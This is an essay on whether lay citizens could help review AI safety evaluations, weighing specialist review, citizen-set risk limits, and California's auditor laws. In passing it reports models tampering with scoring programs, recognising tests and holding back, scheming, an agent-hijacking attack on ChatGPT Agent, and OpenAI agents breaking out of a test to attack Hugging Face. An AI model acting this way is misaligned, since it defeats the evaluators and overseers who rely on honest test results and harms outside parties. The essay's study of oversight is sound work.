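# Lay public participation in the technical review of AI safety evaluations

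## How AI safety evaluations are made and checked, and where the public is absent

A safety evaluation is a test or study of whether an AI system has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously, together with the testers' conclusion. Developers run these evaluations on their most capable ("frontier") systems and use the results to help decide whether to release a system and with what safeguards. Technical review means checking the methods and results of someone else's evaluation and whether its conclusion follows from them. Specialists do nearly all of this review today. It is an open question whether people without technical training could take part, and in what role, partly because hardly any lay body has yet reviewed an evaluation of a frontier system. Most of the evidence on this question comes from medicine, nuclear safety, research ethics and the courts.

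### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation starts from a feared harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills at least 50 people, involves a chemical or biological weapon, or causes more than $1 billion in theft or damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Evaluators can't stage such an event, so they test for an ability that would make it possible. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, set out to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model handles software tasks of different lengths. Task length matters because a model that can work alone for many hours could carry out more of a cyberattack than one that can do so for only ten minutes.

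The designer then needs tasks. METR has a standing suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and summarises a model's performance on it as a "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs for the task. The designer's main worry is whether the tasks resemble the danger. OpenAI observes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and asked them questions as a user would. The answers are weak evidence about a system that opens files, writes programs and browses the web over hundreds of steps.

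The evaluators then try to get the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. A model's failure at a task is reassuring only if it lacks the ability, but it may also fail because the testers gave it poor tools or because its safeguards made it refuse. OpenAI therefore gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without the usual safeguards), and access to the raw chain of thought, the working text the model produces before it answers. It also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its software for letting a model act on a computer.

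The result of a safety evaluation can depend on how much effort the testers put in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US government testers found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers at first thought that an attacker could do nothing with the holes. After further analysis, they combined the holes with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. If they had stopped at their first judgement, they would have wrongly reported, in good faith, that the holes were of no use to an attacker.

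Scoring often requires judgment. METR reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on what it detected in the model's runs and on how it then treated them. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, passing five times honestly, failing three times, and passing twice by tampering with the scoring program. An evaluator who counts the tampering as success reports 70 per cent, one who counts it as failure reports 50 per cent, and one who drops the two runs reports 62.5 per cent (five out of eight). If the developer has promised extra safeguards at 60 per cent, the scoring rule determines whether it must add them.

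A score can also miss mistakes that an AI agent made before reaching its final result. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how AI agents are evaluated, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may pass a check even though the agent made a serious mistake that only the full record of its steps would reveal.

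The evaluator or the developer then compares the result with a risk threshold, which is a preset level of risk or ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the system back. Developers generally write their own thresholds. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Developers report a model's safety evaluations at release in a document called a system card, and OpenAI published its first system card under the framework's second version in 2025.

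Evaluators exercise much of their judgement in turning scores into a written conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the models that Apollo has tested for scheming, which means acting covertly against the intentions of the people in charge. In December 2025, Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a capability and propensity for scheming broadly comparable to that of other recent models, and judged it unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming. The comparison would not establish that judgement without a premise about how safe the other models are. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

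The developer makes the release decision, which is the last step. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. CalMatters describes the law as requiring transparency, not regulatory control.

### Who checks the result in late 2026

The developer's own staff check an evaluation first, and for many claims only they have full access to the evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given the record of this practice in other industries. They add that publishing more would not be enough, since many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose a profession of independent auditors with deep access.

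A small profession of contract evaluators already exists. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who give evaluators access to non-public information usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR disclosed at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol post that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers shared their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each, the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

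Evaluators have an incentive to distort their findings, and some have acknowledged the pressure, though this does not imply that they do distort them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters.

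Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to describe how much confidence an outside evaluation can support. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. The researchers place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. Anyone who reviews an outside evaluation today, expert or layperson, is therefore reading the work of evaluators who had to take much of the company's information on trust.

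Government institutes also test frontier systems, under voluntary agreements with the developers. The American institute, called CAISI when it attacked ChatGPT Agent and since renamed CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence on the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money.

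The newest arrangement is the embedded assessor, an outside specialist who works with a developer's internal systems for weeks or months. The idea gained force in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with four research organisations. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms:

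- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, meaning its tests of whether models behave as intended. Of the four jobs, this one comes closest to technical review.
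- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI describes the access as deep. Its statement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. But the limits are considerable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can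 establish it independently. OpenAI may redact confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its case. Transluce is not allowed to disclose publicly its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessing team, and that the terms differ between assessors. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but much of the article's list matches the terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. The larger gap, according to thezvi, is that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments.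 Boise State Public Radio reports OpenAI's response that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group.

### California's rules for the checkers

California has begun to regulate AI auditors, with two laws enacted on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), creates a class of "independent verification organizations", auditors that a state agency designates for their demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Developers do not have to hire such an auditor before releasing a system. An auditor may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

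AB 1405, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits that the law covers. They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and they must give it a signed report.

Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) describes an executive order of 18 September in which Governor Gavin Newsom told the agency to bring both laws into operation sooner than these dates and to convene experts on stronger ones. The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the governor's summary, which Random Lengths News printed, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports two further proposals that bear on the soft pressure Saurous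 described. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence, and it would consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors so that companies no longer choose their own. The legislature has yet to act on these recommendations.

None of these arrangements appears to include a lay seat, meaning a place for someone without training in the field. OpenAI's four assessors are specialist research organisations. Brundage and colleagues require auditors to have deep expertise. Four people advised on California's November recommendations: two professors who study AI governance, a former acting director of the White House science office, and a former Google and Twitter executive. Neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters' account of their proposals includes a place for lay reviewers.

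A draft of SB 813 came somewhat closer to including the public. The June 2026 version, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a seven-member standards commission with one seat for civil society and one for workers' interests. Those two members would have represented an interest, and might well have been specialists themselves. The enacted law replaces the commission with working groups, which the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes as a way to gather "stakeholder input" on standards. The groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency is also to consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations "as appropriate". The text does not bar the agency from inviting ordinary citizens, but does not require it to.

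The only opening for the general public is in AB 1405, which lets any person report misconduct by a registered auditor. This channel is probably narrow. The auditor's report goes to the audited company, and the official summary of the law mentions no duty to publish it, so an outsider would seldom have much evidence for a complaint.

The public's absence does not reflect indifference to testing. In a spring 2026 survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio, about three in four Californians said government should require tests of advanced models. People who want someone to check the models may not want to do it themselves.

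### What lay people could be asked to do

A lay member is a person who takes part in a review without professional training in the field under review. A nurse or an accountant, for example, is a lay member when the subject is an AI evaluation. Lay members can serve on several kinds of body. A mini-public is a group of citizens whom organisers choose by lot to resemble the population. Its members learn about a question, discuss it and report. On a mixed panel, lay members and specialists decide together. A citizens' panel is a mini-public or similar lay body that hears and questions specialists but reaches its conclusion without them.

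"Public participation in AI" covers at least three tasks, and the task matters as much as the body that performs it. First, people can say what AI should be for and which uses or risks they would accept. Second, they can produce test data, for instance by trying to make a model misbehave. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, discusses one such contest, in which entrants competed for a $500,000 prize pool by submitting findings to a judging panel, and asks who decides what counts as evidence. Third, people can review an evaluation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a reviewer would ask why METR treated the disputed runs as it did, how much the result changes under another rule, and whether the published conclusion makes this clear.

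Most public exercises on AI so far have asked people what AI should be for. Examples include Belgium's 2024 citizens' panel and the forums in which AI companies have asked the public how chatbots should behave. Another is California's consultation platform, Engaged California, which the Office of the Governor of California (2026) presents as a way for residents to give their views on how state policy should respond to AI's effects on work. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the best-documented case, an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, received 734 replies to a questionnaire, and drew 40 participants from the 177 who were willing and available, with weights to correct for age, sex, education and politics. Over four days in November 2025, the participants heard experts and politicians,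 chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for human-made work and help for people who lose their jobs.

The Swiss participants did not review any safety evaluations and were not asked to, but two of their proposals concern checking. They proposed an independent audit body to verify ethical compliance and good practice. They also proposed that politicians, experts and citizens work together to guide and assess how AI strategies are carried out, with audits and citizens' assemblies among the possible means. The participants, one of the few lay groups to have spent several days on AI, did not specify what citizens would do in these assessments.

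There are four competing positions on the public's role in technical review. Under the first, review is left to specialists. Its supporters argue that the faults in an evaluation are technical, and that the remedy for a weak or captive evaluator is a better and more independent one. Under the second, citizens set the limits, including how much risk is tolerable and where the risk thresholds lie, and specialists test systems against them. Under the third, lay members sit on mixed panels, where they examine the evaluation with specialists and share the decision. Under the fourth, a citizens' panel questions the specialists and then reaches its own verdict on whether the evaluation's conclusion holds. Britain's People's Panel on AI questioned specialists in a somewhat similar way about AI policy in 2023.

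## The case for leaving the check to specialists

Many supporters of stricter checks on AI developers want specialists to do the checking. Jerry McNerney, the California state senator who wrote SB 813, told United Nations officials at the launch of a new evaluation group that AI companies would answer to "folks that understand the process, that understand the technology", according to Jefferson Public Radio.

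The case for leaving the check to specialists rests on the claim that judging a safety evaluation takes knowledge that a few days of briefing can't supply. Reviewers who lack that knowledge have to defer to someone who has it, so a lay panel between the specialists and the public would add a step that doesn't check the specialists' work. On this view, money and effort should go into specialists who are independent, securely funded and numerous enough to catch one another's mistakes.

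### Why a lay reviewer would have to defer

Even with good tools and no safeguards in the way, a model may fail a dangerous test by chance. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from the AI policy organisation Fathom, points out that a model can give different outputs for the same input, so a single run is not conclusive. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in twenty, a tester who runs the task ten times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no success.

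The model may also have recognised the test and held back. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat and learn to tell when someone is evaluating them. Even specialists struggle to work out whether a model behaved differently because it recognised the test. This is much harder than asking how many runs the testers made, which a lay reviewer could learn to do in an afternoon.

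The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives the classic argument for deferring to experts. It concerns expertise in general, and this report applies it to AI. When an expert has evidence for a claim, Hardwig argues, a layperson who has none can rationally believe the claim if they have good reason to think the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. This holds even if the layperson could not follow the evidence. However, the layperson's reasons concern the expert's competence and do not strengthen the case for the claim itself.

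Hardwig also separates understanding a study from being able to assess it. He says he might understand research on how mass media affect voters, but could not judge its merits because he does not know the field's methods. This is the main difficulty with briefing a lay panel. A good briefing may enable panel members to follow an evaluation but still leave them unable to judge its quality.

Hardwig allows laypeople to raise objections, even devastating ones. But he thinks only someone with the relevant expertise can tell whether an objection is devastating, so a rational layperson lets the experts rule on it. By this reasoning, a lay panel could usefully question METR or Apollo but could not properly overrule their answers. Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, discusses a stronger doctrine, Grundmann's "Preemption View", under which laypeople should set aside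 their own reasoning altogether once they know what an authority believes. Hicks objects that this framing is too compatible with the idea of a natural hierarchy of intelligence. The case for specialist review can rest on Hardwig's weaker version, which already leaves the verdict with the experts.

The third step follows from Hardwig's point about second opinions. B, who relies on expert A, can ask another expert, C, whether A is reliable, but B has then "only extended and refined this reliance". C may still help by finding a fault in A's work. A lay panel advised by C is in B's position. If the panel just accepts C's judgement, the public could have read C's report directly and lost nothing. The panel adds a check only if its members have some means of judging between experts, as supporters of citizens' panels claim they do.

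A weak point in the argument is its assumption that specialists know how to find the answer. Hardwig says that experts are less likely to be wrong where sustained inquiry is both necessary and effective for settling a question. In AI evaluation, such inquiry may not yet be effective. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, is less pessimistic. He told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals. Weak science gives everyone reason to trust its verdicts less, but it does not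 make a layperson's verdict any better.

Specialists also depend on one another. Hardwig describes a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work. An AI evaluation can draw on cybersecurity, biology and psychology, and an expert in one is nearly a layperson in the others. A specialist panel therefore also relies partly on trust, but if its members are well chosen, each important claim goes to someone who can test it.

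In *Authority*, Willard (1990) accepts that public decision-makers cannot avoid relying on experts and that telling individuals to master complex fields is no solution. He adds that deference tends to close off debate. This is a drawback of leaving the check to specialists, even when they are right.

### The danger of false approval

A lay panel might also do harm by lending public approval to a weak evaluation. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release. NPR reports that SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted. Suppose a citizens' panel had spent a weekend on SecureBio's report, found it clear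 and honest, and approved it. OpenAI could then have announced that members of the public had checked the model's biological safety, even though nobody had done the missing weeks of testing.

Critics of public participation call an arrangement tokenism when it lets people attend and speak but gives them no power over the outcome. Technical review could produce tokenism even when the organisers are sincere, because a lay panel might have the formal power to reject an evaluation but lack the knowledge to use that power.

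This is a prediction, and the closest remark about AI comes from California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who warns in Jefferson Public Radio's report that companies may test models as a performance to reassure the public. She is criticising the companies' testing, so her warning also implies that technical work can create false comfort without citizens taking part. Defenders of specialist review can reply that an evaluation organisation risks its reputation when it endorses bad work, whereas 40 citizens who take part for a weekend have much less to lose.

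### The specialists' own programme

The main proposals for better checking would add specialists and tighten the rules. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between industry and audit work. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors could choose their own measures, and their findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model.

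They propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, the American non-profit that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards, and the body could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. This would be a kind of technical review in which specialists review other specialists' work.

AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, promotes this programme, and part of it is becoming law. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries of them.

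On 18 September 2026, as companies were promising to embed outside assessors, evaluators published their own terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings. They also want evaluators to have the same access as the company's senior employees doing similar work, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on after an unflattering report.

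One existing arrangement appears to fall short of these terms. Anthropic announced in mid-September that the consulting firm Accenture would supply its first embedded evaluators. NPR found that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools, and that the two companies did not mention the possible conflict of interest in their press releases.

The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. This comes closest to the competition between specialists that the case for relying on them depends on. Hardwig thinks bias matters less among peers than between experts and laypeople, because peers can test each other's arguments and will detect the bias.

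Other proposals concern who pays evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI auditing with bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that the frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first capital. Such a fund would stop any one company from rewarding its own evaluator, but the industry as a whole would still have some control over the money. California's advisers suggest having state officials assign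 the evaluations, which would address companies' power to choose their evaluators.

### The objection that evaluators are too dependent

This argument holds only if there are enough independent specialists to do the checking. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits, with no settled source of funding. They can test unreleased models only when developers give them access. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

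People who have worked inside this arrangement describe similar effects. Chan told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side", and he attributed the short testing windows and limited access to this. METR staff member Rif Saurous described a similar "soft pressure" in testimony to California senators, CalMatters reported. Bauer-Kahan, who has heard the same worry from evaluators, asked what they were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts.

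Contact with a company's staff can also cause tension. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding assessors. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

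These conditions weaken Hardwig's assurance that peers will expose bias. A computer science professor can assess an evaluation's published reasoning far better than a layperson can. But if the evaluation is based on confidential evidence that the developer has not shared with her, she also has to take that evidence on trust.

### Whether better funding rules are enough

Defenders of specialist review reply that evaluators' dependence on AI companies calls for better funding rules, and that lay reviewers would not cure it. A lay panel would need access from the same companies, and someone would have to choose and pay its members. The panel would often read reports by evaluators under pressure and would have little chance of noticing what those evaluators had left out. This is a good reply to the claim that lay review would remedy conflicts of interest. Pooling the money or taking away the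 company's choice of auditor would address the cause.

Evaluators also depend on AI companies for access to their models. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. NPR quotes METR's own disclosure that these benefits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." A pooled fund could replace the free computing but could not give evaluators access to a developer's unreleased model. To secure that access, Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio's reporter that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy the law.

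Greater reliance on the state would also expose evaluators to political control. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that in October the Trump administration stopped blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models. The institute's public funding had not protected its access. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, raise a similar concern about a different expert body, which they say needs independence from states as well as industry. They add that naming donors does not manage the donors' influence, which applies equally to evaluators who rely on disclosure.

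Funding rules also would not change the evaluators' outlook. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members give high priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties do not show that a finding is wrong, but if most available specialists share assumptions about which dangers matter, adding more from the same circles may leave those assumptions unquestioned. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) cites a paper co-written by Bogen, which notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

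Hardwig himself accepts that laypeople can rationally refuse to defer when an expert has an interest in the outcome, acts in bad faith or yields to pressure from colleagues. Some of the evidence for this requires no knowledge of biology. Laypeople can see that SecureBio had four days for work that often takes at least 20, and they can ask why Accenture is evaluating a company whose products it promotes. Lay reviewers could then say that they lacked good reason to trust an evaluation, but they could not conclude from the conflict of interest that the model was dangerous.

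His argument also covers only claims for which there can be evidence. One belief he says he holds without having the evidence himself is that nuclear power plants are not safe "(enough)". Engineers can estimate how likely an accident is, but how unlikely it must be for a plant to count as safe enough also depends on what people are willing to risk.

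## The case for citizens setting the limits and specialists testing against them

If "safe enough" depends partly on what people are willing to risk, specialists can't settle it by testing alone. One response is for citizens to decide how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit, for specialists to test whether an AI system stays within that limit, and for citizens to judge afterward whether the company and its evaluators respected it.

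This position accepts much of Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts. Laypeople would defer to biologists on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but they would decide for themselves whether a better tool for medical research is worth a small increase in that danger.

### Why citizens would choose the aims

The political philosopher Christiano (2012), in *Deliberative Systems*, defends this division of labor between citizens and specialists for democratic government in general. He starts from the economist Anthony Downs's worry that citizens have no selfish reason to study policy, since one vote has so little effect. Christiano adds that even conscientious citizens have jobs and households, and that mastering the details of policy is a full-time job.

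He would give citizens the part of the work that ordinary life prepares them for. They choose society's "basic aims", meaning the things it values for their own sake, the trade-offs between them, and the limits on what the state may do in pursuing them. Politicians, officials and scientists work out the means, and citizens are still in control if these specialists pursue the aims faithfully.

Christiano argues that people learn their own values and interests through daily life, so expertise matters less for choosing aims than for designing policy. The choice of aims is also more likely than a scientific theory to favour one part of society, so everyone has a stronger interest in having a say in it. *The Division of epistemic labor in democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) sets out a related objection to rule by experts, which is that knowing more political facts does not entitle someone to decide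 what is good for other people.

The arrangement fails if the specialists pursue aims of their own, or if officials who aren't scientists ignore the science. Christiano thinks shared aims, overlapping knowledge, competition and sanctions can prevent this. Overlapping knowledge works as a chain. A cybersecurity tester explains a result to a policy analyst who knows some computing, the analyst explains it to a legislator or a journalist, and they explain it to the public. Some content is lost at each step, most seriously what a listener would need to choose between rival theories. A citizen at the end of the chain might learn that two evaluators disagree about a model without being able to tell who is right.

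Competition is supposed to help here. Rival parties and interest groups have their own experts, who have a motive to expose the other side's mistakes, and an expert caught in a clear error loses standing. Both mechanisms are weaker in AI evaluation because there are few evaluators and much of the evidence is confidential, so rivals often can't check it. Christiano claims only that his division of labour can work, and he says the evidence even for that is incomplete.

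The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher gives public values a larger role in specialists' work. In *Science in a Democratic Society*, his "well-ordered science" covers which questions to research, which results to accept as public knowledge, and how that knowledge is accessed and used. According to the philosopher Henry Richardson, Kitcher rejects both a science answerable only to its own standards and majority rule by "untutored citizens". Kitcher's standard is what people would conclude in an ideal conversation, after scientists had taught them what they needed to know.

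Applied to AI, Kitcher's standard would cover both which dangers evaluators test for and how much evidence they need before announcing that a model lacks an ability. A strict division of labour would leave the second question to specialists. A drawback of Kitcher's standard is that it relies on an ideal conversation, which nobody can observe. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, doubts that the arguments for measuring science against such a conversation succeed. A real mini-public can only approximate one, and its members can be tired, badly briefed or short of time.

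### From principle to procedure

Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist who studies risk, developed a three-step procedure. Stakeholders name the criteria for a good decision, specialists estimate how each option would perform against those criteria, and citizens weigh the options.

Suppose a developer has a model with unusual skill in biology. Patients' groups, hospitals, biosecurity officials and the developer might name four criteria: deaths from misuse, medical benefit, fair access and cost. Specialists would then estimate the results of releasing the model to everyone, releasing it only to vetted researchers, or holding it back. Citizens would use those estimates to choose an option and explain their choice. They wouldn't have to come up with an acceptable probability of disaster from scratch, which is hard for anyone. But the procedure relies on the specialists' estimates, which are poor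 in AI.

Mini-publics can take the time to work out what a society values and how much risk it will bear. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate did similar work when it turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals and debated who should carry the burden. Mini-publics are poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. Citizens can decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, though they can't manage one as it happens.

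Citizens can also review incidents after they happen. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. If citizens had already set rules on when a company must stop its agents and whom it must tell, an assembly could now ask whether OpenAI followed them. Specialists would need to establish how the agents got out, what happened and when, because an assembly would be little use for that work. The citizens would then judge whether the company's conduct was acceptable.

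### Two AI versions

In the fullest recent proposal, citizens would choose how AI models should behave. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, serving two-year terms, choose three model "constitutions", which are documents of values and instructions that developers use in training models. After three months of briefing, council members would select from texts submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. They would not draft anything themselves.

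Companies could ignore the result, but they would give up federal contracts that require a model trained on one of the three constitutions. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same models. The government's testing institute, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the time of his proposal, would analyse the submissions and evaluate how models trained under each constitution perform. It would also call for a review if the models' abilities went beyond what the constitution covers. The next council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices.

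The plan gives citizens a real decision with money behind it, but a constitution doesn't necessarily set a risk threshold. It might forbid a model to help with biological weapons without settling how often the model can be tricked into breaking that rule before it is unfit for use. Frazier also asks CAISI to make sure that no submission poses "undue risks". His design therefore leaves the institute to decide which risks are undue, even though this position reserves decisions about acceptable risk for citizens. CAISI would probably also play a central part in preparing the council's training materials, and it would struggle to do all this on its small budget.

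An earlier exercise let the public influence what evaluators measure. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how, in June 2023, 1,000 Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex, income and region completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure when making AI safe for the public. They chose between pairs of endings and could add their own. OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond.

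The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote all of the top five. The highest-ranked statement was a demand that people fully understand AI models and a worry about over-reliance on something they don't understand. Participants gave higher priority to oversight and governance in general than to any particular danger, and among the dangers they ranked misuse highest.

This was a survey with a ranking tool, so most participants never discussed anything or heard a specialist. They chose which risks mattered, but did not say how much of any risk they would accept. The Collective Intelligence Project also removed statements it could not act on, including one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. That is understandable in an exercise meant to produce evaluations, but a body that sets limits must be free to conclude that no level of risk is worth taking.

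### Who sets the limits now

Developers set the limits themselves. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are setting the tolerances by which others judge their systems, without democratic deliberation. California's SB 53 makes these company-written limits legally enforceable by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

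Few specialists think companies alone should set the thresholds. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated 98 statements in late 2024 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Leaving thresholds to companies alone got the lowest average of all, −1.43, and leaving them to governments alone got −0.42. The experts preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, which averaged 1.08.

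They were less enthusiastic about input from the general public, which scored 0.66, well below input from academic institutions (1.43) and below input from AI companies (1.12). Some participants warned that people without technical knowledge might have little to contribute. These are specialists' opinions about their own role, and the questionnaire did not separate deciding how much harm is tolerable from deciding which test score signals it, so respondents could not indicate that citizens should do the first but not the second.

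Schuett and colleagues also ran an online consultation open to anyone. It had 45 participants, at least three of whom had taken the expert survey. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on two workshops for representatives of academia, industry, civil society and government. Such consultations broaden the range of specialists and advocates who are heard, but they don't show what the general population would accept.

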